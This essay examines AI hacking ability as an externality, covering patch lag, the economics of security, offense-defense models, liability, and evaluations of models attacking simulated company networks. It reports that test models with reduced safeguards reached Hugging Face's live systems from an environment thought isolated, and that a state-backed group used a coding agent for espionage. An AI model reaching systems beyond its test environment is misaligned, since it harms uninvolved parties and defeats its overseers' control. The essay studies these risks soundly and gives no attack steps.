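# When an AI Model's Hacking Ability Becomes a National Security Concern

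## What is a capability externality?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Most of the people who could be affected will never use the model.

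In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that nobody in the transaction pays for. For example, suppose a beekeeper sells honey. The bees also pollinate the orchard next door for free, and they sometimes sting the orchard owner's children without the beekeeper paying for the harm. The beekeeper considers only the honey when deciding how many hives to keep.

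A capability externality is an effect of a model's abilities on people who neither build nor use it, and for which its developer neither pays nor receives payment. It can do harm or good. If a criminal uses a model to break into a clinic's records, the patients bear a loss that appears nowhere in the developer's books. But Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free component that countless programs use to play video. FFmpeg's maintainers fixed it, and a great many people who have heard of neither FFmpeg nor Anthropic now have slightly safer software. (AI safety writers use a very similar phrase for something else: Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, mean by "capabilities externalities" the gains in general ability that come as a side effect of research meant to make models safer.)

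### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that could let someone make the software do something its owner did not allow, such as hand over private files. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. A *patch* is a software update that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only those who install it.

*Disclosure* means reporting a vulnerability to the software's maker and, later, publishing it. A published vulnerability usually has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, or that attackers are already using before a fix exists. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical post on the model (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), defines an *N-day* as a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched.

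A *hardened target* is a system with strong, current defences. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, has that reputation. Hardening comes in degrees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built one practice network with what it regards as basic hardening: anti-virus software on every machine, outdated protocols switched off, and cryptographic signatures on all traffic to prevent tampering. But the network had no human defenders responding to alarms, according to the institute's statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5. A report that a model "can hack" therefore means rather little unless the reader knows what sort of target it faced.

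### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

Imagine that three volunteers maintain a free software component that opens scanned documents. It is in a hospital's records system, a bank's phone app and several million home computers, and most of their owners don't know it's there. In 2011 one of the volunteers made a small mistake in the code that nobody noticed.

The flaw harms no one for fifteen years, although it is present on every system that runs the component. Fifteen years is realistic, since the oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

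Then, in the spring of 2026, someone finds the flaw. If the finder is a criminal or a spy, the flaw is now a zero-day and all the users are exposed at once. The hospital has no patch to install, and the finder has every reason to keep quiet. If the finder is a security researcher, she reports the flaw privately to the three volunteers. This is much better, but the users are still as exposed as they were the day before, because a second person could find the same flaw, perhaps with the same AI model.

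A fix then takes time, because the volunteers have to read the report, decide whether it is right, and write the fix, all while handling other reports. AI agents now report vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them, according to *MobileCybench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that search Android apps for flaws. Anthropic hires professionals to check its most serious findings before sending them on, partly to avoid flooding maintainers, but this also takes time. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Researchers commonly set a deadline for the fix. Anthropic allows 90 days, plus up to 45 more, and then publishes the details. All users remain at risk until a fix arrives, and a deadline that ran out too early would increase that risk.

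The first fix may also fail. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair flaws in non-public software environments, then attacked the repaired software again. In 92 of 524 test intervals, another exploit succeeded after the repair had stopped the original one. The intervals were not independent, so this is not a general failure rate for patches, but it shows why a maker should attack its own fix before relying on it.

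Suppose the volunteers fix the flaw correctly and publish the patch in August with a CVE number. Anyone who installs it that day is protected from the flaw, but everyone else is in more danger than before, because the patch reveals that there was a flaw and roughly where. Turning such public information into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it faster and more cheaply, with no human help, from little more than a CVE number and a pointer to the change in the code. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge software users to install security updates much sooner than they usually do.

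The home computers in the story update themselves overnight. The bank rebuilds its app within a week, then waits for its customers to download the new version. The hospital's records system gets no update, because the firm that sold it has since changed hands and the new owner no longer supports the product. The patients whose records it holds are now the most exposed. They didn't choose the component or the update schedule, and quite possibly none of them has ever used an AI model.

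### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker in this scenario needs two abilities, and the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating them. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness, for instance by reading the code for places where it mishandles a computer's memory. Exploit development is working out how to use a known weakness to cause unauthorised behaviour, which can be anything from a crash to running the attacker's own programs.

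*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as "a ladder, not a single outcome", and scores a model on 16 separate steps, from getting the faulty line of code to run to gaining complete control. Lee and Brumley note that human experts also need different skills to trigger a bug than to turn it into a weapon. Many flaws never get far up the ladder. For example, Carlini and colleagues think the old FFmpeg flaw, though real, would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

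AI models show the same split between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public model before Mythos Preview, was good at finding vulnerabilities, but it turned those it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits did not break into a complete browser. Anthropic also tested two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on widely used open-source software. They made some progress on nearly the same share of targets (79.4% and 80%), but Opus 5 produced complete exploits for 4 targets and Mythos 5 for 13. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI agents in realistic practice networks, also hints at this split. Most agents did much better when told where in a web application to look, while telling them the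 type of flaw brought smaller and less consistent gains.

Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding flaws and from writing exploits for them. The criminal and the researcher could both have found the imaginary flaw above. A maintainer with a long queue of reports can use a working exploit to confirm that a reported flaw is real. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, were unimpressed by what Mythos Preview found in their code, but they noted how few false alarms it raised. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at producing exploits, which it can use to check its own findings. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that used the model on their own systems, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, and this helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

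A developer can seldom tell from a request whether the user wants to defend software or attack it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may be about to patch the code or to attack somebody who runs it. Anthropic has tried to separate the two uses by the form of the software. It lets any user have Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, the version programmers write and read, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable version that companies ship, because people who search those for flaws are more often attackers without access to the source. This seems sensible as a rule of thumb, but it can do little to protect open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

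It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given model. Heldt and colleagues scored AI models on attack and repair in five nonpublic environments. Repair scores were higher in two environments, and attack scores were higher in three.

### Why a developer cannot simply leave the ability out

By Anthropic's account, a model can develop hacking ability without being taught it, so leaving it out of training may not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities. They call them "a downstream consequence" of the model's general progress in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and add that this progress also made the model better at patching.

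The explanation is plausible because finding vulnerabilities relies on abilities that ordinary programming also requires. *SWE-Test* (2026), another set of tests for AI agents, divides vulnerability discovery into three abilities: understanding code in depth, correcting course in response to feedback, and exploring the different paths a program can take. Programmers need all three to find ordinary bugs, and so do coding assistants. A developer that removed these abilities would leave its assistant with little commercial value.

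Stronger evidence came in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's launch text in Willison (2026), and according to that text the company "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks for both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The newer model was nonetheless far better at them:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets on which the model made some progress | 38.5% | 79.4% |
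| Full exploits of known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 |
| Complete exploits on *ExploitBench* | 2 | 99 |

Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, so the figures reflect ability and not what an ordinary user could obtain. Neither model had the training, so a change of policy between them cannot explain the rise. Readers have to take the company's word about what went into each model, but a developer has no evident motive to overstate how hard its models' hacking skills are to control. Withholding the training may still have some effect, since Opus 5 remains well behind Mythos 5 at producing complete exploits, but other differences between the two models could equally explain that gap.

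Avoiding deliberate practice is also a weaker measure than it sounds, because models learn from enormous amounts of public text, including much about software security. In a few tests on old Linux flaws, Mythos Preview referred to exploitation guides that were already public. A developer might therefore also filter such material out of the training data, which works well for some dangers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites research in which filtering out documents suppressed abilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one of those experiments, a small model that had never seen the material was ten times as resistant to later training in that knowledge as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

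This approach looks less suited to hacking. A developer could remove guides to exploitation, but if *SWE-Test* is right, most hacking skill comes from understanding code. Records of ordinary bug fixes also reveal vulnerabilities, and filtering out such material would make the model a worse programmer. Anthropic says it experimented with a similar effort to "differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison cannot show how much the experiment achieved.

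Developers can also deliberately improve this skill. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that coding model as the first the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. It scored 77.6% on a set of professional hacking challenges, up from 67.4% for the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from this training, because the score on a general test of working at a computer's command line rose by slightly more, from 64.0% to 77.3%. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, it was already planning and testing as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level of cyber ability in its own safety rules.

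## How do the costs and benefits reach people who never use the model?

A model's hacking ability can harm outsiders in five main ways. A customer can misuse the model. The model can reach systems outside its developer's test environment. Someone can copy the model or build another that is equally capable. The flaws it finds can overwhelm the people who have to fix them. Published fixes can also help attackers. The main benefit reaches outsiders more simply, because a fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it, including people who paid nothing.

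### How the harm travels

The most familiar case is a customer who uses the model to attack someone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work of spying on about thirty organisations in 2025. The attacker pays the developer the ordinary price of using the model, which can be very low. The paper cites a British government report from March 2026 in which one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. The rest of the harm falls on the organisation that the attacker breaks into and the people whose records it holds. These victims have no contract with the developer, and the customer is the one who broke the law, so the developer seldom has to pay for the damage.

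A model can also do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models for others. Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this wording shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Responsibility matters for the economics too, because OpenAI decided how much to spend on isolation, while Hugging Face had no say in that decision but had to deal with the intrusion. OpenAI should be easier to hold responsible than a developer whose customer misuses a model, because it ran the models itself and Hugging Face knows whom to blame. But rules about release would not have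 helped, because the models had not been released.

Once others have a model with the same hacking ability, the original developer cannot control how they use it. A thief can steal the model's trained parameters, a competitor can train another model to imitate its answers, or a rival can develop the ability independently. In May 2026 Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of them. The harm from a copy falls on the people attacked with it. The original developer has a commercial reason to prevent theft, since a thief could undersell it, but that reason extends only to its own lost sales. Responsibility is less clear when a rival develops the ability independently. A developer that shows an ability is possible may well encourage others to pursue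 it, but no court or accountant could say what share of the later harm it caused.

The volume of flaw reports causes harm even without an attacker. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share with confirmed or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. This is probably an undercount, because reporters don't always mention that they used AI. Many of the early reports were wrong. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for reports after the share they could confirm as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April that share had recovered to about 16%.

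Vulnerability reports have improved, but maintainers have found them harder to handle. The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, which their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Before the break, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Stenberg describes checking each claim, judging how serious it is, writing the patch, working out when the flaw first appeared and drafting a public notice, all on top of a fifty-hour working week. A reporter can now get an AI model to produce a working demonstration of a flaw with a prompt or two. The maintainers have no legal obligation to respond, but do so for their users, their reputation and a few support contracts. The AI model's developer owes them nothing for their time. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic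 to slow down.

Even a published patch creates a risk, because it "provides a roadmap to the bug", as Anthropic's researchers wrote in a study covered by Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026). The software's maker acts responsibly by publishing the patch, but the risk falls on those who install it late, which most organisations do. The Hacker News (2026) cites the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which puts the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to be using at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched only 26% of such flaws.

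Not everyone who runs outdated software is careless. IT staff at a large American power company found an old copy of curl's code library on their machines, with several publicly known vulnerabilities, and asked the curl team to update it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had to refuse because another program had installed the copy, and only that program's maker could safely replace it. The power company first had to find out which program it was. Nobody did anything wrong in this exchange, and any eventual damage would be very hard to trace back to an AI developer.

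### How the benefit travels

The benefits also reach people who pay nothing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos Preview, and everyone who updated Firefox got the fixes. Stenberg estimates that there are about thirty billion installations of curl, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment, and a single fix can benefit all of them.

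Economists would expect too few people to pay for something like this, and that is what happened at curl. During the July break Stenberg kept supporting paying customers, which gave worried companies a good reason to sign up, but none did. He concludes that commercial users weren't worried, but they may have expected somebody else to keep curl safe, as somebody always has.

AI developers fund some of this work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it promised $4 million to groups that work on open-source security and set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model. The company gets goodwill and future customers in return, but most of the protection goes to people who will never pay Anthropic anything.

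Mosk points out that finding a flaw is useful only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, and his early evidence suggests that some of the firms with first access did find flaws before attackers did. Someone also has to fix the flaw. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. The company knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that outsiders had to take the company's figures on trust. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period is over, which meets part of the complaint. It had also attributed the low number of patches in May partly to how recent the reports were. Some lag is inevitable because new reports keep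 arriving, but 12% is still low in November. The dashboard also counts a patch as soon as the maintainers release it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

### Why too little security gets bought

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, because the people in charge of a system often don't bear the losses when it fails. In their best example, bank cards, a US bank generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

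Ordinary computer owners face a weaker version of the same problem. Anderson and Moore repeat the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop their computer from joining an attack on Microsoft.

A group's security also depends on how its members' efforts combine. Anderson and Moore illustrate Varian's model of this with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. In a war of attrition, everyone's efforts add up, and the model predicts that whoever gains most relative to their effort will do the work while everyone else free-rides. Finding software flaws depends on total effort, so an AI model that makes searching easier can help a great deal. Installing patches is often more like guarding the wall, because one unpatched machine can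 let an attacker into the whole network. Easier searching does little to protect that machine and may put it at greater risk.

The market might correct all this if buyers could tell secure software from insecure software, but mostly they can't, so a maker that spends more on security has trouble charging more for it. Misuse safeguards on AI models have a further disadvantage because they usually protect someone other than the customer who pays for the model, and a customer doing honest security work may find them a nuisance.

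The usual legal remedy is to make the party best able to manage a risk pay for the harm it causes. This assumes that such a party exists and can do something useful. With bank cards, that party was plainly the bank. When an attacker uses an AI model to exploit an old flaw in a hospital's records system, the candidates include the AI developer, the software's maker and the hospital, and each can point to something the others failed to do.

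### Does more effort favour attack or defence?

Cheap AI models let attackers and defenders search harder for software flaws. Researchers disagreed about whether more searching is good long before these models existed. Anderson and Moore describe Eric Rescorla's argument that when software has very many flaws, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. On this view, publishing patches may do more harm than good unless attackers were likely to find the same flaws. Andy Ozment then studied the operating system FreeBSD and found that people tend to rediscover the same flaws there, which is a reason to look for them.

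Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, put the question into a simple model. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker profits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of useful flaws is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose the system has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. The middle column below follows from the formula. The last column differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe in one assumption, that the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds.

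| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Useful to the attacker if the defender fixes every find at once | Useful to the attacker if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the original model, more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. The two sides mostly find different flaws at first, but with enough effort the defender finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker little to use. This is the theoretical basis for a common view among security experts that AI will help attackers first and defenders in the long run. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), for instance, reports that experts expect the attackers' advantage to last two or three years.

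But this good outcome depends on prompt patching. If the defender fixes half of its finds or fewer, the attacker's position never gets worse in the table, however thoroughly both sides search. Only 12% of Anthropic's reports have patches, and organisations fully fix only 26% of actively attacked flaws. Both figures are far below half, which suggests that the speed of repair now matters more than the speed of discovery. They don't prove that attackers are winning, because neither measures exactly the fix rate used in the model and more fixes are on the way.

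The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. The Decoder describes a case that gives some sign of this overlap. A researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches, but within hours, people who had found it independently broke the secrecy. Overlap helps defenders only if they repair flaws quickly. If both sides run similar models and a flaw stays in a maintainer's queue for two months, an attacker has quite likely found it too.

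Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a finite stock of flaws, with none added during the contest. They say the long-run advantage goes to defenders only if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, instead assumes that new code keeps adding flaws and that genuine findings join a queue for repair. If findings arrive faster on average than the repair team can handle them, the queue grows without limit, and faster discovery makes the backlog worse.

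Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems, built around a few well-connected hubs, in which AI had made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity led to a lower final risk score (0.657) than weakening the connections between systems by 60% (0.828), and doing both gave 0.623. These results point the other way from the paper's abstract, where Faghani writes that separating systems can do more than faster repair in networks of this kind. Faghani chose the settings and did not fit them to a real company, so the ranking matters more than the exact scores.

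*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Otherwise, a few flaws that stay open unusually long attract enough attacks to drive up the average across all flaws. A short typical patching time is therefore little reassurance if a long tail of systems, like the power company's, takes much longer to patch.

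All these models have one attacker and one defender, or nearly so. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the costs of attack and defence fall unevenly on different organisations. The same AI model may help a large bank with its own security team but leave a small clinic worse off, because the clinic faces better-equipped attackers and has nobody to run the defensive tools.

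### A release decision in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer expects to earn $100 million by releasing a model. Outsiders would gain $50 million from the flaws it helps fix, but there is a 1% chance that the release costs them $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. The developer could spend $10 million on safeguards, which would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $80 million.

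| Expected value, $ million | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +100 | +90 |
| Fixes for outsiders | +50 | +50 |
| Losses to outsiders | −200 | −80 |
| Society as a whole | −50 | +60 |

The safeguards turn the release from a $50 million loss for society into a $60 million gain. The developer's own accounts include only the first row, where the safeguards appear as a $10 million loss. A developer that cares about outsiders may pay for them anyway, but it will then have $10 million less to spend than a rival that doesn't.

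Full liability would make the developer pay for the losses. Releasing without safeguards would then lose it $100 million, and releasing with them would earn it $10 million, so it would buy the safeguards and release. The safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $120 million in expected losses, so they are worth buying as long as the developer expects to pay at least a twelfth of the damage, or about $1.7 billion if the worst happens. A small company could not pay that, and a large one might reasonably doubt that anyone could trace the damage to its model. Insurance may not fill the gap, because Anderson and Moore note that insurers avoid risks that can hit many clients at once, as a flaw in widely used software can.

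Liability can also deter developers too much, because they pay for the harm but earn nothing from the fixes. If the safeguards cut the chance only to 0.5%, the developer would expect to owe $100 million in damages and earn $90 million, so it would withhold the model even though releasing it would leave society $40 million better off. Paying developers for useful fixes would correct this.

The risk of losing business gives a developer some of the same incentive as liability. If a disaster would cost it $2 billion in lost business, the safeguards pay for themselves. Anderson and Moore cite research finding that companies' share prices were more likely to fall after a security breach if confidential information had leaked, and a study of privacy breaches in which prices fell but eventually recovered. But those companies had lost data in their own care. If the breach happens at a hospital that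 has never dealt with the AI developer, customers may not connect it to the developer.

A regulator could instead make the safeguards a condition of release. The developer would comply, because it would earn $90 million with the safeguards and nothing without them. Nobody would need to prove after a disaster who had caused it. But the regulator would have to know in advance which safeguards work, since a rule requiring $10 million of useless paperwork would cost the developer the same amount.

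The probabilities are the weakest part of this kind of calculation. Without safeguards, the release benefits society only if the chance of disaster is below 0.75%. Two well-informed people could easily put that chance at 0.5% and 1%, and no developer has made hundreds of similar releases from which to estimate it. The case for the safeguards depends less on the exact probability. If they remove 60% of the risk, they are worth their cost even when the original chance is only about one in 1,200. This assumes that the safeguards work and that the harm would come from this model in particular. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model without safeguards, much of the $20 billion risk will remain whatever the first developer does.

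## How well can current models break into systems?

As of December 2026, OpenAI's best models can take over a small, carefully built company network without human help if their safeguards are off and nobody is defending the network. They can also find and exploit unknown flaws in some widely used software, but they still fail against most of the harder targets.

### Three kinds of test

Security researchers have long trained on puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, and testers now give similar puzzles to AI models. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weakened system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. A flag is either right or wrong, so the puzzles are easy to mark and repeat. The AI Security Institute sorts its puzzles into four levels. The lowest suits someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but little about security,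 and the highest suits an expert. A high score shows that a model has the individual skills, but not that it can combine them or break into a system that nobody deliberately weakened.

A cyber range is a simulated network that tests whether a model can combine the skills an attack requires. The tester connects several machines as a company might, then gives the model a starting point and a goal, such as control of the whole network. The model has to plan, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails.

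Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete about 3% of its attacks. At 96% per step it will complete about 27%, and at 99% about 72%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these completion rates are too low, but they help explain why success rates on simulated networks can rise from almost zero to nearly 100% within months.

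Tests on real software come closest to actual attacks. Some give the model a flaw that the maker has already fixed and ask for a working exploit. Others ask the model to look for unknown flaws in current software, which may have none. Carlini and colleagues prefer unknown flaws because a model cannot have memorised them from its training text and the makers can fix whatever it finds. But nobody can responsibly publish the details before the fix, so outsiders have to take early claims partly on trust. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by publishing digital fingerprints of various undisclosed findings, which will later let readers confirm that the company already had them in April.

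### Simulated networks

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

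The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given network access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that the two models were nearly equal. Ten attempts are too few to tell. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The puzzle results are also inconclusive. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but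 that gap is smaller than the one between the institute's two figures for Mythos Preview.

The results also depend on which version of a model is tested and how many tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, the tester allows. The institute allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. In its first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes equipment that runs industrial machinery. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave its partners has since completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

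The institute then built a much harder network. Zero Energy simulates a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months. In earlier networks the institute had planted a weak route for the model to find, but this time it planted none. Three OpenAI models tried it:

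| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with writing it. The median figures are also impressive. The attempts in the British government's March report cost only about £65 each, but no model had completed The Last Ones by then. By November, a complete attack on a network with much better security typically cost $168.

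The models' methods also surprised the institute. Both versions of Astra formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its simulated networks before. They worked without internet access, whereas in an evaluation that began in July, the institute had given models access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

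But a mistake in Zero Energy's setup gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that Astra can take over a network from within than that it can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

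GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that it would succeed on this network at least three times in four. All the runs used the same network, though, which was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Such a network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to navigate.

Even so, the institute believes the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its top cyber rating, Critical. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This seems right despite the setup error, because attackers often get a foothold, for instance with a stolen password, and a company's internal defences are supposed to stop them going further.

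The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, had no results for other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. A week later, the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that neither the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, had completed the institute's hardest network. This does not show that OpenAI is ahead, because Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

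CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long, multi-stage attacks from the security firm Irregular, allows a rough comparison between companies. Epoch AI checked with Irregular in June that the scores each company published were comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has since added the two newest OpenAI results:

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
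| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

If Irregular has not changed the tasks since June, GPT-6 Astra was about twice as good at them as the model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The table is a better guide to the speed of progress than to how the companies rank, because it leaves out the current best models from Anthropic and Google, and Gemini 3 Pro is two generations behind the rival models it lists.

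### Real software

Anthropic's best-known result on real software is the Firefox comparison described earlier, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If their experience is typical, the model supplies much of the expertise that an attacker would otherwise need years to acquire.

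Independent researchers soon produced tests hard enough to measure this properly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two of them. *ExploitBench* uses 41 old flaws in V8, the component that runs the code in web pages in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives a vulnerable version and the fix, and an automated check measures how far its exploit gets. Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to produce any completed two, with the help of privately built software.

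ExploitGym is broader, with 898 old flaws in V8, the core of the Linux operating system and a range of open-source programs. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The main version of the test is easier because it switches off the standard defences. But its developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of those that do. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts.

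By September the harder of these tests, *ExploitBench*, was already too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. But all 41 flaws in the test are public, so the model may have read about them in training, a problem researchers call contamination. To check, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's score fell to 39% on this version, though it again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text.

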